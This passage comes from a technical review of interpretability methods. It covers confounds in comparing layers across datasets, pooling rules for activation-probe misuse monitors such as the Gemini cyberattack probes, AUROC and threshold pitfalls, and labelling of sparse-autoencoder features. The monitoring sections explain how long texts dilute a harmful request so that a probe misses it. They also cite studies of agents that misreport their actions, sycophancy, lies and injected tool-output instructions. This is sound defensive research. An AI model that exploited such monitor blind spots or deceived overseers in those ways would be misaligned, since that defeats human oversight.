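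The type of disturbance mattered much more. When Li and colleagues moved activations towards those of another text instead of the average, the whitespace effect three tokens ahead was between −0.013 and +0.014. Scoring by the log probability of the target instead of accuracy made the pooled result negative for Qwen but left it positive for Llama and Gemma.

A second problem appeared in the tests that used the other-text disturbance and scored ordinary next-token predictions. The CAI for content words was positive in all five models tested, at +0.009 to +0.015. Token type could not explain this, because all the targets were content words.

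The likely explanation is that the intact models predicted more of GSM8K's content words correctly, which left more correct answers to lose. Suppose that disturbing the early layers destroys 90% of a model's correct predictions on any dataset, and disturbing the late layers destroys 70%:

| | Intact accuracy | Early damage | Late damage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 60% | 54 points | 42 points | 12 points |
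| Encyclopedia | 40% | 36 points | 28 points | 8 points |

The CAI is +4 points, even though the layers have the same relative importance in both datasets. Li and colleagues separated the targets that the intact model got right from those it got wrong, then matched both datasets to Wikitext's proportions of each. The content-word effect fell to between −0.003 and +0.003, and none of the results differed reliably from zero. Matching the datasets only on input features, such as whether a token had appeared before, left a smaller positive effect.

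### Predicting the problem from the tokenizer

Li and colleagues also designed a test for the whitespace problem that needs only the tokenizer, so researchers can use it before running a model. It compares two datasets on their share of whitespace targets, average number of characters per token and overall mix of target types.

A pair is high risk if the first dataset's whitespace share is at least 4.5 percentage points higher, its tokens are at least 0.5 characters shorter, and the mixes differ by more than a small minimum. It is low risk if the whitespace shares are within 2 points and the token lengths within 0.35 characters. Some other pairs are medium risk or ambiguous. The test does not rate pairs whose first dataset is code with a lot of structural whitespace.

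The table shows some of the pairs they tested, with the CAI for Qwen, Llama and Gemma in that order. TinyStories contains simple children's stories, FACTOR-News contains news, and the others are sets of questions or problems.

| Datasets | Rating | Whitespace gap | CAI, all targets | CAI without whitespace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K and TinyStories | High | 7.4 points | +0.025, +0.041, +0.028 | −0.029, −0.028, −0.024 |
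| GSM8K and FACTOR-News | High | 6.2 points | +0.034, +0.047, +0.035 | −0.018, −0.027, −0.021 |
| DROP and Wikitext | Medium | 3.0 points | +0.008, +0.018, +0.012 | −0.021, −0.028, −0.014 |
| MATH and Wikitext | Medium | 0.8 points | −0.009, +0.006, +0.012 | −0.024, −0.031, −0.008 |
| ARC and Wikitext | Low | −1.7 points | +0.004, −0.009, +0.007 | +0.005, −0.024, +0.007 |
| StrategyQA and FACTOR-News | Low | −0.7 points | −0.005, −0.007, +0.001 | −0.006, −0.008, +0.001 |

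Across the high- and medium-risk pairs, the CAI for all targets was positive in 14 cases, and removing whitespace made it negative in all 14. In the remaining pairs, removing whitespace changed it from positive to negative in 2 of 10 cases.

The test's predictions also held in each of three models for all five pairs that it had rated high or low risk before the experiments. But five pairs is a small sample, and both high-risk pairs included GSM8K, which the researchers had already used to set the test's thresholds. No result yet shows that a high rating is reliable for datasets unrelated to GSM8K.

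Whitespace share alone would have been a poor guide. MATH has only 0.8 points more whitespace than Wikitext, yet whitespace had a CAI of +0.43 to +0.64 on MATH. The test flagged this pair because MATH's tokens are much shorter. Code has far more whitespace than prose, but its whitespace effect is much less consistent. Whitespace in code is mostly line breaks and indentation, whereas in GSM8K it is single spaces. The test also can't detect the second problem, because that requires running the model to find out which targets it already predicts.

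### A procedure for comparing layers

Li and colleagues recommend a set of checks that mostly reuse predictions an experiment has already collected. With small changes, the same steps work for probes:

1. Report the mix of cases in each dataset. For predictions, this means the share of each target type and the average characters per token. For probes, it means context lengths and, where relevant, how common the words are.
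2. Save the target token alongside each right or wrong answer, then calculate the layer effect separately for each type. Report how many examples each result rests on, because rare types give noisy estimates.
3. Recalculate the overall effect with the same mix for both datasets. Try each dataset's own mix, and leave out any type that dominates the result. If the sign changes, report the separate effects instead of a single conclusion about depth.
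4. If a positive effect remains, separate the targets that the intact model predicts correctly from the rest and compare the datasets again.

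## Pooling a probe's scores over a long text

The studies of layers used probes to find out where a model holds information. AI companies also use probes to catch misuse. The model already computes its activations, so scoring them adds almost no computation. A monitor of this kind reads one layer and scores every token. A pooling rule then combines the token scores into one number for the whole text, and the monitor raises an alarm if that number is above a threshold.

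### The pooling rules

A linear probe has a learned vector $w$ and gives token $t$ the score $s_t = w \cdot a_t$, where $a_t$ is the activation vector at that token. For a text of $n$ tokens, these are the usual rules:

| Rule | Score for the whole text |
|---|---|
| Last token | $s_n$ |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t s_t$ |
| Maximum | $\max_t s_t$ |
| Moving average, then maximum | $\max_t g_t$, where $g_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha) g_{t-1}$ and $g_0 = 0$ |
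| Highest windowed mean | $\max_t \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} s_{t+j}$ |
| Softmax | $\sum_t \frac{e^{s_t/\phi}}{\sum_r e^{s_r/\phi}}\, s_t$ |
| Learned attention | $\sum_t \frac{e^{q \cdot a_t}}{\sum_r e^{q \cdot a_r}}\, s_t$ |

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists all of these pooling methods except the moving average. Using only the last token can be enough because the model can attend to all earlier tokens at that position, so its activations may already summarise the text. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the moving average gives half the weight to the current token, a quarter to the one before, and so on. The softmax rule is close to the mean when $\phi$ is large and to the maximum when $\phi$ is small. Learned attention uses a second trained vector, $q$, to set each token's weight separately from its score. Many attention probes have several heads and add up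 their results.

For a linear probe, averaging the activations and then scoring the average gives the same result as scoring each token and then averaging the scores. The order does matter for the maximum. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, take the maximum of each learned feature separately and score the combined vector. If one token has features (1, 0), another has (0, 1), and both features have a weight of 1, each token scores 1 but the combined vector (1, 1) scores 2, even though neither token has both features. Taking the maximum of each feature helps when the evidence is spread over several tokens, but it can also produce a high score by combining features from unrelated parts of a text.

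### Dilution

Suppose that a 100,000-token document contains a harmful request of 20 tokens. The probe gives those tokens +5 and all the others −1, and the threshold is 0. The mean is

$$\frac{20 \times 5 + 99{,}980 \times (-1)}{100{,}000} = -0.9988$$

A harmless document scores −1, so the request barely raises the score. In a text of 100 tokens, the same request gives a mean of +0.2 and sets off the alarm. The mean falls to zero at 120 tokens, and the monitor misses the request in any longer text.

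Lowering the threshold helps less as the text gets longer. If token scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the mean of $n$ scores has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. The request raises the mean by $120/n$, which is $120/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations. As the text grows from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens, this rise shrinks from 3.8 to 0.38 standard deviations, and the best possible AUROC for the mean falls from 0.996 to 0.61. Real documents also differ in average score because of topic or style, which makes a small rise even harder to detect.

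The table below shows how five rules score the 100,000-token document, assuming its last token is harmless. The third column gives the scores when the 20 harmful tokens are scattered far apart. The fourth gives the scores for a harmless document in which a single token happens to score +5.

| Rule | Harmful tokens together | Harmful tokens scattered | One stray token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | −1 | −1 | −1 |
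| Mean | −0.9988 | −0.9988 | −0.9999 |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Moving average ($\alpha = 0.5$), then maximum | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Highest mean of 10 tokens | 5 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Taking the maximum gives a high score wherever the request appears in the text, but the stray token produces the same score. The stray token no longer produces a high score under the windowed mean, but neither does a request that is scattered through the text.

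### Accumulating false alarms

Stray tokens become more likely as texts get longer. If each harmless token has a chance $p$ of exceeding the threshold, and the tokens are independent, the chance that the maximum raises a false alarm is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

For $p$ = 1 in 100,000, this gives:

| Tokens in the text | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
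| 1,000,000 | 99.995% |

Keeping the rate at 1% for texts of a million tokens would take a $p$ of about 1 in 100 million.

Neighbouring tokens have similar activations, so their false alarms tend to occur together and are not independent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives limits that hold whatever the dependence. If the false alarm rate per token is $p$, the rate for a text of $n$ tokens is at least $p$ and at most $np$ (or 1, if $np$ is larger). With a rate of 0.001% per token and 10,000 tokens, the rate for the whole text is between 0.001% and 10%. The rate per token is therefore a poor guide to the rate per document, which can only be found by testing the monitor on long harmless documents.

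Averaging scores over a window makes harmless text less likely to exceed the threshold by chance. If harmless scores are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, about one token in 740 exceeds a threshold of 2. The mean of ten such scores has a standard deviation of only 0.32, so exceeding 2 would require a value 9.5 standard deviations above average, which practically never happens. The benefit is smaller when neighbouring scores rise and fall together.

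### The Gemini probes

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind encountered both problems when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). They trained the probes on 3,175 texts: 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 short harmless requests and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The activations came from a layer halfway through the model. They left long texts out of the training data because of the cost.

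The researchers made the long test texts by adding code from public repositories to short requests. The harmless texts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They built the harmful texts in a similar way, with the attack request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

They chose each probe's threshold $\tau$ on a separate set of short texts by minimising a weighted average of two error rates:

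$$\tau^* = \arg\min_\tau \frac{50\,\text{FPR}(\tau) + 5\,\text{FNR}(\tau)}{55}$$

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of ordinary requests that the probe flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of attacks that it misses. In the error measure, one percentage point of FPR counts as much as ten points of FNR. The researchers trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest error on this measure.

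The table shows eight of the probes. The first two are linear, and the other six start by passing the activations through a small network. In those six, "maximum" means that each head takes its highest-scoring token and the probe adds the results.

| Pooling in training | Pooling in use | Short attacks missed | Short harmless flagged | Long attacks missed | Long harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
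| Mean | Mean | 13.7% | 1.1% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Mean | Moving average, then maximum | 11.4% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | Attention | 10.0% | 0.3% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention | Maximum | 8.4% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Maximum | Maximum | 15.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Windowed attention | Highest windowed mean | 8.6% | 0.7% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Windowed attention | Maximum | 8.1% | 0.5% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
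| Attention, with long texts | Attention | 9.4% | 0.6% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

On short texts, the mean-pooled linear probe looked slightly weaker than the others, but on long texts it missed nearly every attack. The attention probe did almost as badly on long texts, even though its learned weights are supposed to pick out the tokens that matter.

Dilution can explain this too. Suppose the probe learns to give each harmful token four times the weight of a harmless one. In a text of 100 tokens, 20 harmful tokens then get half the total weight. In a text of 100,000 tokens, the same 20 get 0.08%, and with the scores used above the pooled score is −0.995. To give them half the weight in the long text, the probe would need a ratio of about 5,000 to 1, which it would not learn from a set of short texts.

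### Separating pooling from training

The table makes it possible to separate three influences: the pooling rule in use, the rule in training and the training data.

The first two linear probes had the same kind of training, so pooling explains most of the difference between their results. Replacing the mean with the moving average and maximum reduced missed attacks from 99.1% to 1.7%, but raised false alarms from 0.5% to 13.6%. Switching the attention probe to a maximum had a similar but larger effect. Both probes had evidently learned something from short training texts that also applies to long ones, but averaging had hidden it.

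The pooling method used in training also affects the results. Three of the probes take the maximum score when in use, and they flagged 44.0%, 7.8% and 1.9% of the long harmless texts. The probe trained with attention had the highest rate. Attention could give a stray high score almost no weight during training, so training did little to discourage such scores. Training with a maximum or a window penalises them directly.

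Training on long texts can solve the problem without changing the pooling rule. An attention probe trained on both short and long texts missed 1.3% of long attacks, while one trained only on short texts missed 87.9%. Attention pooling can therefore handle a million tokens if the probe learns its weights on texts of that length. But training on long texts cost 22 times as much, and the windowed probe did nearly as well without it.

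These comparisons are not perfectly controlled, because each row has its own threshold and its own best starting point. Kramár and colleagues also report results with the weight on missed attacks reduced from 5 to 1, which raises the thresholds. The windowed probe then missed 10.0% of long attacks instead of 3.0%, and flagged 0.4% of harmless texts instead of 1.2%. The ordinary attention probe missed 92.2% of long attacks. The weight therefore has a large effect on the windowed probe's error rates but doesn't explain why the ordinary attention probe fails.

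Small differences between the better probes mean little. Nearly all the percentages for missed long attacks match whole numbers out of 231 texts, so 3.0% would be seven missed texts and 1.7% would be four. The figures for the probe trained on long texts don't fit the same totals, so its test set may have been different. Probes that take a maximum also varied much more between starting points.

When the test texts resemble the training texts, the choice of pooling rule hardly matters. On nine public classification datasets, the attention, maximum and windowed probes had median AUROCs between 0.970 and 0.983, and ordinary attention had the highest.

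### When other rules win

Taking the maximum suits a short signal in a long text. Fujikawa and Sato argue this for false statements, which may occupy only a few tokens of a model's answer. They also proved that averaging reduces how much a probe can learn from each example. If $s$ of $T$ tokens are informative and the others contribute nothing, the squared length of the training gradient is larger under the maximum by a factor that grows as $(T/s)^2$. For 5 informative tokens among 1,000, $(T/s)^2$ is 40,000. Their method, which takes the maximum of each feature separately across tokens, improved more on probes that read one fixed position when the answers were long.

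But the maximum can also do worse than any other rule. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared three rules on short texts, testing whether an answer was true and whether a review was positive. The table gives the AUROC for the last token and the change from switching to another rule:

| Task | Model | Last token | Change with maximum | Change with mean |
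|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.957 | −0.051 | −0.016 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.957 | −0.092 | −0.007 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.969 | −0.101 | −0.013 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.983 | −0.043 | +0.006 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.968 | −0.078 | +0.015 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.982 | −0.054 | +0.009 |

The test favored the mean over the maximum. The researchers recalculated the probe from averaged activations for the mean, but for the maximum they took a probe fitted to last tokens and applied it to every token, where it may not work. The result shows that changing the pooling rule after a probe has been fitted can make it perform worse, as the attention-trained Gemini probe also showed. As the researchers point out, it doesn't show that a probe fitted to all tokens would do worse.

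The best pooling rule depends largely on where in the text the evidence is. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested several probes on Llama-3.1-8B. For sycophancy, where the model agrees with a user's false claim, a last-token probe was best and the two mean-pooled probes were worst. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.879 on a new subject. The replies followed a template, and the sycophantic ones differed from the honest ones mainly in the last word. Detecting conversations with serious consequences required information about the whole situation. Rules that used every token scored 0.737 to 0.774, and the last-token probes scored about 0.69.

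The best pooling method also varied in other studies. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found that the last token was best for detecting statements about environmental issues, while the maximum was best for social issues and corporate governance. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) scores each step of an AI agent's work and takes the highest score, but this was best or tied for best on only 3 of 13 datasets. The maximum worked well when one step, such as giving up, decided the outcome. On arithmetic, where a mistake affected several steps slightly, averaging the three highest scores worked better.

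On one of the paper's arithmetic datasets, taking the maximum score gave 0.631 and using the last step's score gave 0.669. A simple method that reads only the text also scored 0.669. The paper kept the maximum because its authors had chosen it in advance, and picking the best rule after seeing the results would have made the probe look better than it was. A fair way to choose a rule is to compare the options on validation data, with texts as long as those the monitor will read.

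Learned pooling avoids the choice between a mean and a maximum but adds parameters. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, compared three probes for detecting toxic requests using F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms. A fixed mean or maximum scored 73.5 with about 3,000 parameters, a simple learned weighting scored 80.5 with about 100,000, and a larger attention network scored 84.5 with about 35 million. The difference in size may explain some of the gain. All three probes pooled over layers as well as tokens.

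Pooling can matter much less than how researchers train the probe in the first place. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained deception probes by giving a model the same factual statements under two instructions, one to be honest and one to be deceptive. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B and calculated how much of the variation in AUROC came from each choice:

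| Choice | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the two instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Which tokens to average | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The last row compares averages over different parts of the response, such as its first five tokens or all but its last ten. It doesn't compare the mean with the maximum, and it doesn't show what happens in documents where dilution is severe. The shares also depend on how many options the researchers tried, and they wrote 57 new pairs of instructions but tried only five token selections. Even so, on one dataset the choice of instructions changed the AUROC from 0.374, which is worse than guessing, to 0.697, so trying more pooling rules would have been a poor use of time.

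### What AUROC hides

Most of these comparisons use AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) explain in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching or shifting them all in the same way leaves it unchanged. This makes it useful for comparing probes whose scores have different scales. But a monitor needs a threshold, usually one that produces very few false alarms.

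Suppose one text in 10,000 is harmful and a monitor has the same error rates as the windowed Gemini probe on long texts. Out of a million texts, it would catch 97 of the 100 harmful ones and flag about 12,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the texts it flagged would be harmful. Kramár and colleagues suggest having a language model check the uncertain cases, which made up about 8% of texts in their best combination.

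Two probes with the same AUROC can behave very differently at a strict threshold. Imagine 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless texts:

- Probe A gives 20 harmless texts a higher score than any harmful one, and ranks all the other harmless texts below the harmful ones.
- Probe B ranks 98 harmful texts above every harmless one, and puts the other two at the very bottom.

Each puts 2% of the pairs in the wrong order, so both have an AUROC of 0.98. With a limit of 1% false alarms, probe A catches nothing and probe B catches 98%. In general, an AUROC of $A$ guarantees only that the share of harmful texts caught at a false positive rate of $f$ is at least

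$$1 - \frac{1-A}{f}$$

An AUROC of 0.98 guarantees a true positive rate of at least 60% at a false positive rate of 5%, and nothing at 2% or below. Taking the maximum over long texts tends to produce probes like A, because a few stray tokens can push harmless texts to the top of the ranking.

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) found a large gap of this kind. They gave AI agents everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, under pressures that might lead them to misreport what they had done. They then used a probe to detect false claims in records of the agents' work, scoring each run by its highest token score. Gao tested probes on requests with serious consequences, on whether a model was about to refuse, and on agents that read a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. The first two of Gao's monitors below combine activations with information from the text.

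| Monitor | AUROC | Caught at 1% | Caught at 2% | Caught at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, false claims | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Zhang and colleagues, any deception | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |
| Gao, serious consequences | 0.957 | – | – | 64.2% |
| Gao, refusals | 0.935 | – | – | 71.9% |
| Gao, malicious instructions | 0.922 | – | – | 0% |

The percentages at the top are the target false alarm rates. The false-claims probe caught all the deceptive runs at 5% but fewer than a fifth at 1%. There were only 37 deceptive runs, so 18.9% is 7 runs and 56.8% is 21.

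Zhang and colleagues set these false alarm rates per turn but counted detections per run. A run averaged 16 turns, so if alarms were independent, a rate of 2% per turn would mean a false alarm in 28% of honest runs. The actual share must have been lower if the AUROC compares the same run scores. At this threshold, 43.2% of deceptive runs raised no alarm, and every honest run that raised one scored higher than all of those deceptive runs. If $f$ is the share of honest runs with an alarm, the honest run scored higher in at least $0.432f$ of all pairs of one honest and one deceptive run. An AUROC of 0.979 means this happened in at most 2.1% of pairs, so $f$ is at most 4.9%. Most of the false alarms on honest runs must therefore have fallen in a few of them, unless the turns used to set the threshold were unusually noisy.

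An AUROC can also average over easy and hard cases. When several kinds of harmful text share the same harmless comparison set, the overall AUROC is the average of their separate AUROCs, weighted by the number of examples of each kind. If 90% of lies are perfectly detectable and the probe can only guess at the other 10%, the overall AUROC is 0.95. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for two lie detectors, but its test set mixed lies the model was instructed to tell with lies it told unprompted. The detectors recognised the instructed lies almost perfectly but barely distinguished the unprompted ones from the truth.

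### Setting a threshold

How closely a monitor meets its false alarm target depends on the harmless texts used to set the threshold. On the malicious-instruction task, Gao chose thresholds for a false alarm rate of 10%, but two of the monitors had rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test data. The test grouped attempts into sets of ten at the same task, and a single alarm on a safe attempt counted against the monitor. The test included 38 cases with an unsafe attempt, fewer than the 40 that Gao had required in advance, so the finding that 0% were caught is also tentative.

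There is a minimum number of harmless texts for any target. Suppose that a researcher sets the threshold at the highest score among $m$ independent harmless texts. The true false alarm rate will exceed $\alpha$ only if all $m$ scores happened to miss the top share $\alpha$ of the distribution, which has a probability of at most $(1-\alpha)^m$. To keep this probability below $\delta$, the researcher needs

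$$m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

For 95% confidence, that means 59 texts for a rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. In another test, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few even for a rate of 10%, so Gao set no threshold.

The texts must also come from the same distribution as the ones the monitor will see. Ten thousand short texts would satisfy the formula, but they would not show how often the monitor flags a document of a million tokens. Splitting a document into thousands of passages doesn't help either, because the passages are not independent.

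### Detection and cause

A reliable probe score still doesn't show what would change the model's behaviour. Suppose one activation equals a truth signal (+1 or −1) plus noise, and a second activation equals the noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, which leaves the truth signal. But adding the probe's direction to the activations would change both, and changing the second has no clear connection to truth, because it is the same on average for true and false statements.

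Sadeghi and Becker tested whether this difference matters in practice. They compared a range of directions, from one close to the best probe to the difference between the average activations of the two classes. They added each direction to the activations, scaling each one so that it changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the direction that steered best in all three models was closer to the difference in averages than the best probe was.

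Bajwa and Poesio found the same pattern for deception and for serious consequences, but the reverse for sycophancy. They also found that, on new deception scenarios, steering the model by adding a direction changed its answers about whether a transcript was deceptive, but hardly changed how deceptive its own replies were.

A good score also doesn't show that the model has a hidden intention. Gao points out that a model's activations are a fixed function of all the text it has been given, so a sufficiently powerful classifier with access to the same text could do at least as well as any probe. A probe may need less compute or training data, but its success doesn't prove that it has found information that isn't in the text.

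Zhang and colleagues tested the false-claims probe in *AgentDecept* on runs by Gemini models. They had no access to Gemini's activations, so they fed the transcripts to another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that instead. The AUROC of 0.979 therefore measures how well GLM-4.7-Flash's activations reveal false claims in another model's transcript, not what happened inside Gemini when it made them.

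## Describing and scoring sparse features

A researcher who trains a probe decides in advance what it should detect. SAE features come without names, and a dictionary can have millions of them, so researchers mostly leave the work of describing and scoring them to language models:

1. Choose the activation above which a feature counts as active.
2. Collect texts in which the feature is active, usually those with the highest activations.
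3. Have a language model read these texts and write a short explanation of what they have in common.
4. Have a language model use the explanation to predict where the feature is active, and score its predictions.
5. Average the scores over a sample of features.

A different choice at any of these steps can change the final number while the dictionary stays the same.

### How often features fire

A feature's firing frequency is the share of tokens on which its activation is above zero. Adding up the firing frequencies $p_j$ of all the features in a dictionary gives the mean number of active features per token:

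$$\bar{L}_0 = \sum_j p_j$$

Papers usually report the mean number of active features per token as a measure of sparsity, but this mean doesn't show how often each feature fires. If a dictionary of 10,000 features has a mean of 100 active per token, every feature could fire on 1% of tokens, or 100 features could fire on every token while the other 9,900 never fire.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average. But the share of dead features rose from 2% in the smallest dictionary to 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest.

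A feature counts as "dead" here if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens, so the label depends on the sample size. A feature for something that occurs once in 30 million tokens would have a 72% chance of being labeled dead.

Even among live features, the average can mislead. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) studies how reliable feature scores are, using a dictionary of 65,536 features for the language model Apertus-8B, with a mean of 160 active per token. At that rate, the average feature should fire about 780 times in the study's sample of 320,000 tokens. Yet of 2,000 features picked at random, only about 250 ever exceeded the study's activation threshold of 100. Activations in this model run into the hundreds and thousands, so the rest fired weakly or not at all.

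### Choosing what counts as active

Suppose that a feature fires on 1,000 tokens. On 50 of them its activation is 10, and 95% of those tokens are about bridges. On the other 950 its activation is 1, and only 10% are about bridges. Its precision, the share of firings that are on the concept, depends on how we count:

| Which firings count | Calculation | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | (47.5 + 95) / 1,000 | 14% |
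| Only those above 5 | 47.5 / 50 | 95% |
| All of them, weighted by activation | (475 + 95) / (500 + 950) | 39% |

A threshold of 5 makes this look like a clean bridge feature, but it also removes two thirds of the bridge tokens on which the feature fired (95 of 142.5) and cuts the firing frequency to a twentieth. None of the three figures measures how often a text mentions a bridge without the feature firing.

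The right figure depends on the use. For a monitor that raises an alarm when activation exceeds 5, the relevant precision is 95%. For a claim about what the feature does inside the model, the weighted figure is a better starting point, because a feature's contribution to the reconstructed activation vector is proportional to its activation. Each strong firing contributes ten times as much as a weak one, but the weak firings together make up 950 of the 1,450 units of activation. A researcher could test whether the weak firings affect the output by setting only those to zero.

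### Strong and weak firings

Real features show the same pattern. Templeton and colleagues chose four features with clear meanings and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 firings of each on a scale from 0 (the feature has nothing to do with the text) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text). The strongest firings fitted the proposed meaning closely, and the fit got worse as activation fell. One feature's strongest firings were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, but its weaker ones included other bridges and tourist attractions. A feature for transit infrastructure fired weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use.

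In earlier work at Anthropic on a one-layer model, how specific one feature looked depended on how strongly it was active. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. That share was 25% when the feature was barely active and 98% when its activation was above 5.

Templeton and colleagues list several possible reasons for the decline. Weak activation could mean the model is less confident that the concept is present, or that the text is about something related. The dictionary could be imperfect, or the researchers' description of the feature could be slightly wrong. A threshold is a sensible way to remove noise, but if the description is too narrow, the threshold also discards the weak activations that would show how to correct the description.

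They also report that setting weak activations to zero can make features more specific without making the reconstruction much worse. This suggests that weak activations carry little information overall. But the reconstruction error is an average over tokens, so it could stay low even if weak activations matter on a few inputs.

### Labels from the strongest examples

If a language model labeled the bridge feature from its 20 strongest firings, about 19 would be about bridges, and the label would be "bridges". If it saw 20 firings picked at random, on average only one would be strong and about three would be about bridges, so the model might find no pattern.

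Templeton and colleagues illustrate each feature with texts from the 20 that activate it most strongly, and link to a larger random sample. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested Anthropic's claims on Llama 3.1 and objected to labelling features from the texts that activate them. Automatic labels are based only on these texts, so they contain no information about the feature's effect on the model's output. They can also leave out odd activations and hide how much a feature depends on context. Ronge and colleagues also found it difficult to tell features with similar themes apart.

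Replacing the top examples with others also has drawbacks. According to earlier work that van der Ben and colleagues review, top examples lead to short, specific explanations that miss the rest of the feature's activity. Random examples cover more of that activity, but a sample spread evenly over activation levels can make the explanation too broad. Writing separate explanations for strong and weak activations is one way to avoid this.

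The source of the examples matters as well. For one Apertus feature, van der Ben and colleagues got four unrelated explanations from four collections of text:

| Source of the texts | Explanation | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile (mixed web text) | Headings, titles or introductions | 0.68 |
| C4 (cleaned web text) | Physical properties or processes | 0.77 |
| Wikipedia | Attribution of statements or beliefs | 0.82 |
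| GitHub | Assembly language code | 0.82 |

The simulation score measures how well a language model can predict the feature's activations from the explanation, with 1 being a perfect score. All four explanations scored well on texts from their own source, but a researcher who had used only one source would have had no reason to suspect that the other three explanations existed. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, warns that the labels supplied with a dictionary are usually poor on new kinds of text, and recommends writing new labels from the texts under study.

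### Testing a label on new text

Researchers can test a feature's label by checking whether it fits the feature's response to new texts. Templeton and colleagues did this for a feature that fired on a misspelled variable name in Python. The feature also fired on the same mistake in two other programming languages but not on spelling mistakes in English prose, so it was not a general typo detector. But it did fire on division by zero, so "misspelled variables" was too narrow a label. They concluded that the feature responds to a broad range of errors in code.

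He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, automated this kind of test. A language model writes new texts from the label alone, and the researchers check whether they activate the feature. They compared the default labels on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, with labels by stronger models and by an explainer they had trained themselves. The table shows success rates in per cent for two layers of each model:

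| Source of the label | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia default | 21, 28 | 34, 28 | 38, 16 |
| GPT-5 | 39, 49 | 54, 47 | 35, 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40, 49 | 56, 50 | 44, 19 |
| SAEExplainer | 46, 55 | 58, 52 | 54, 27 |

The default labels failed most of the time. One described a Gemma feature as responding to coding syntax and web development, but a text about HTML written from that label produced an activation of 0. The new explainer's label mentioned the Dart programming language and some of its libraries, and a text written from it produced an activation of 136.

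This test is also biased. He and colleagues trained their explainer to prefer labels whose texts reached a high maximum activation. A label that names one strong trigger can score very well on that measure even if it omits everything else the feature responds to. For example, the label "bridges" would easily pass for the bridge feature, although 86% of that feature's firings are on something else.

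### Scoring an explanation

Van der Ben and colleagues compared four common scores:

| Score | What the language model does | How the score works |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts how active the feature is | Correlation with the real activations, from −1 to 1 |
| Detection | Says which texts activate the feature | AUROC |
| Fuzzing | Says whether the marked tokens are ones that activate the feature | AUROC |
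| Purity | Rates how clearly each text expresses the concept | Average precision, which is high if the texts with the highest activations express it |

An explanation can have a high detection score but low precision. In this study, the test mixed each feature's 10 strongest texts with 10 random texts in which it did not fire. The explanation "bridges" would score very well on such a test, because the strongest texts are nearly all about bridges and random texts rarely are. The test would include none of the 950 weak firings. A better test of the whole feature would include them and report results for each level of activation.

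### Average scores in trained and random models

Researchers judge a dictionary by averaging the explanation scores of a sample of its features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked whether a high average shows that the dictionary has found something the model learned. They trained dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. One kind of copy kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. Another randomised those too, and a third used the model's state before any training. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise for every token, so that the same token never had the same vector twice.

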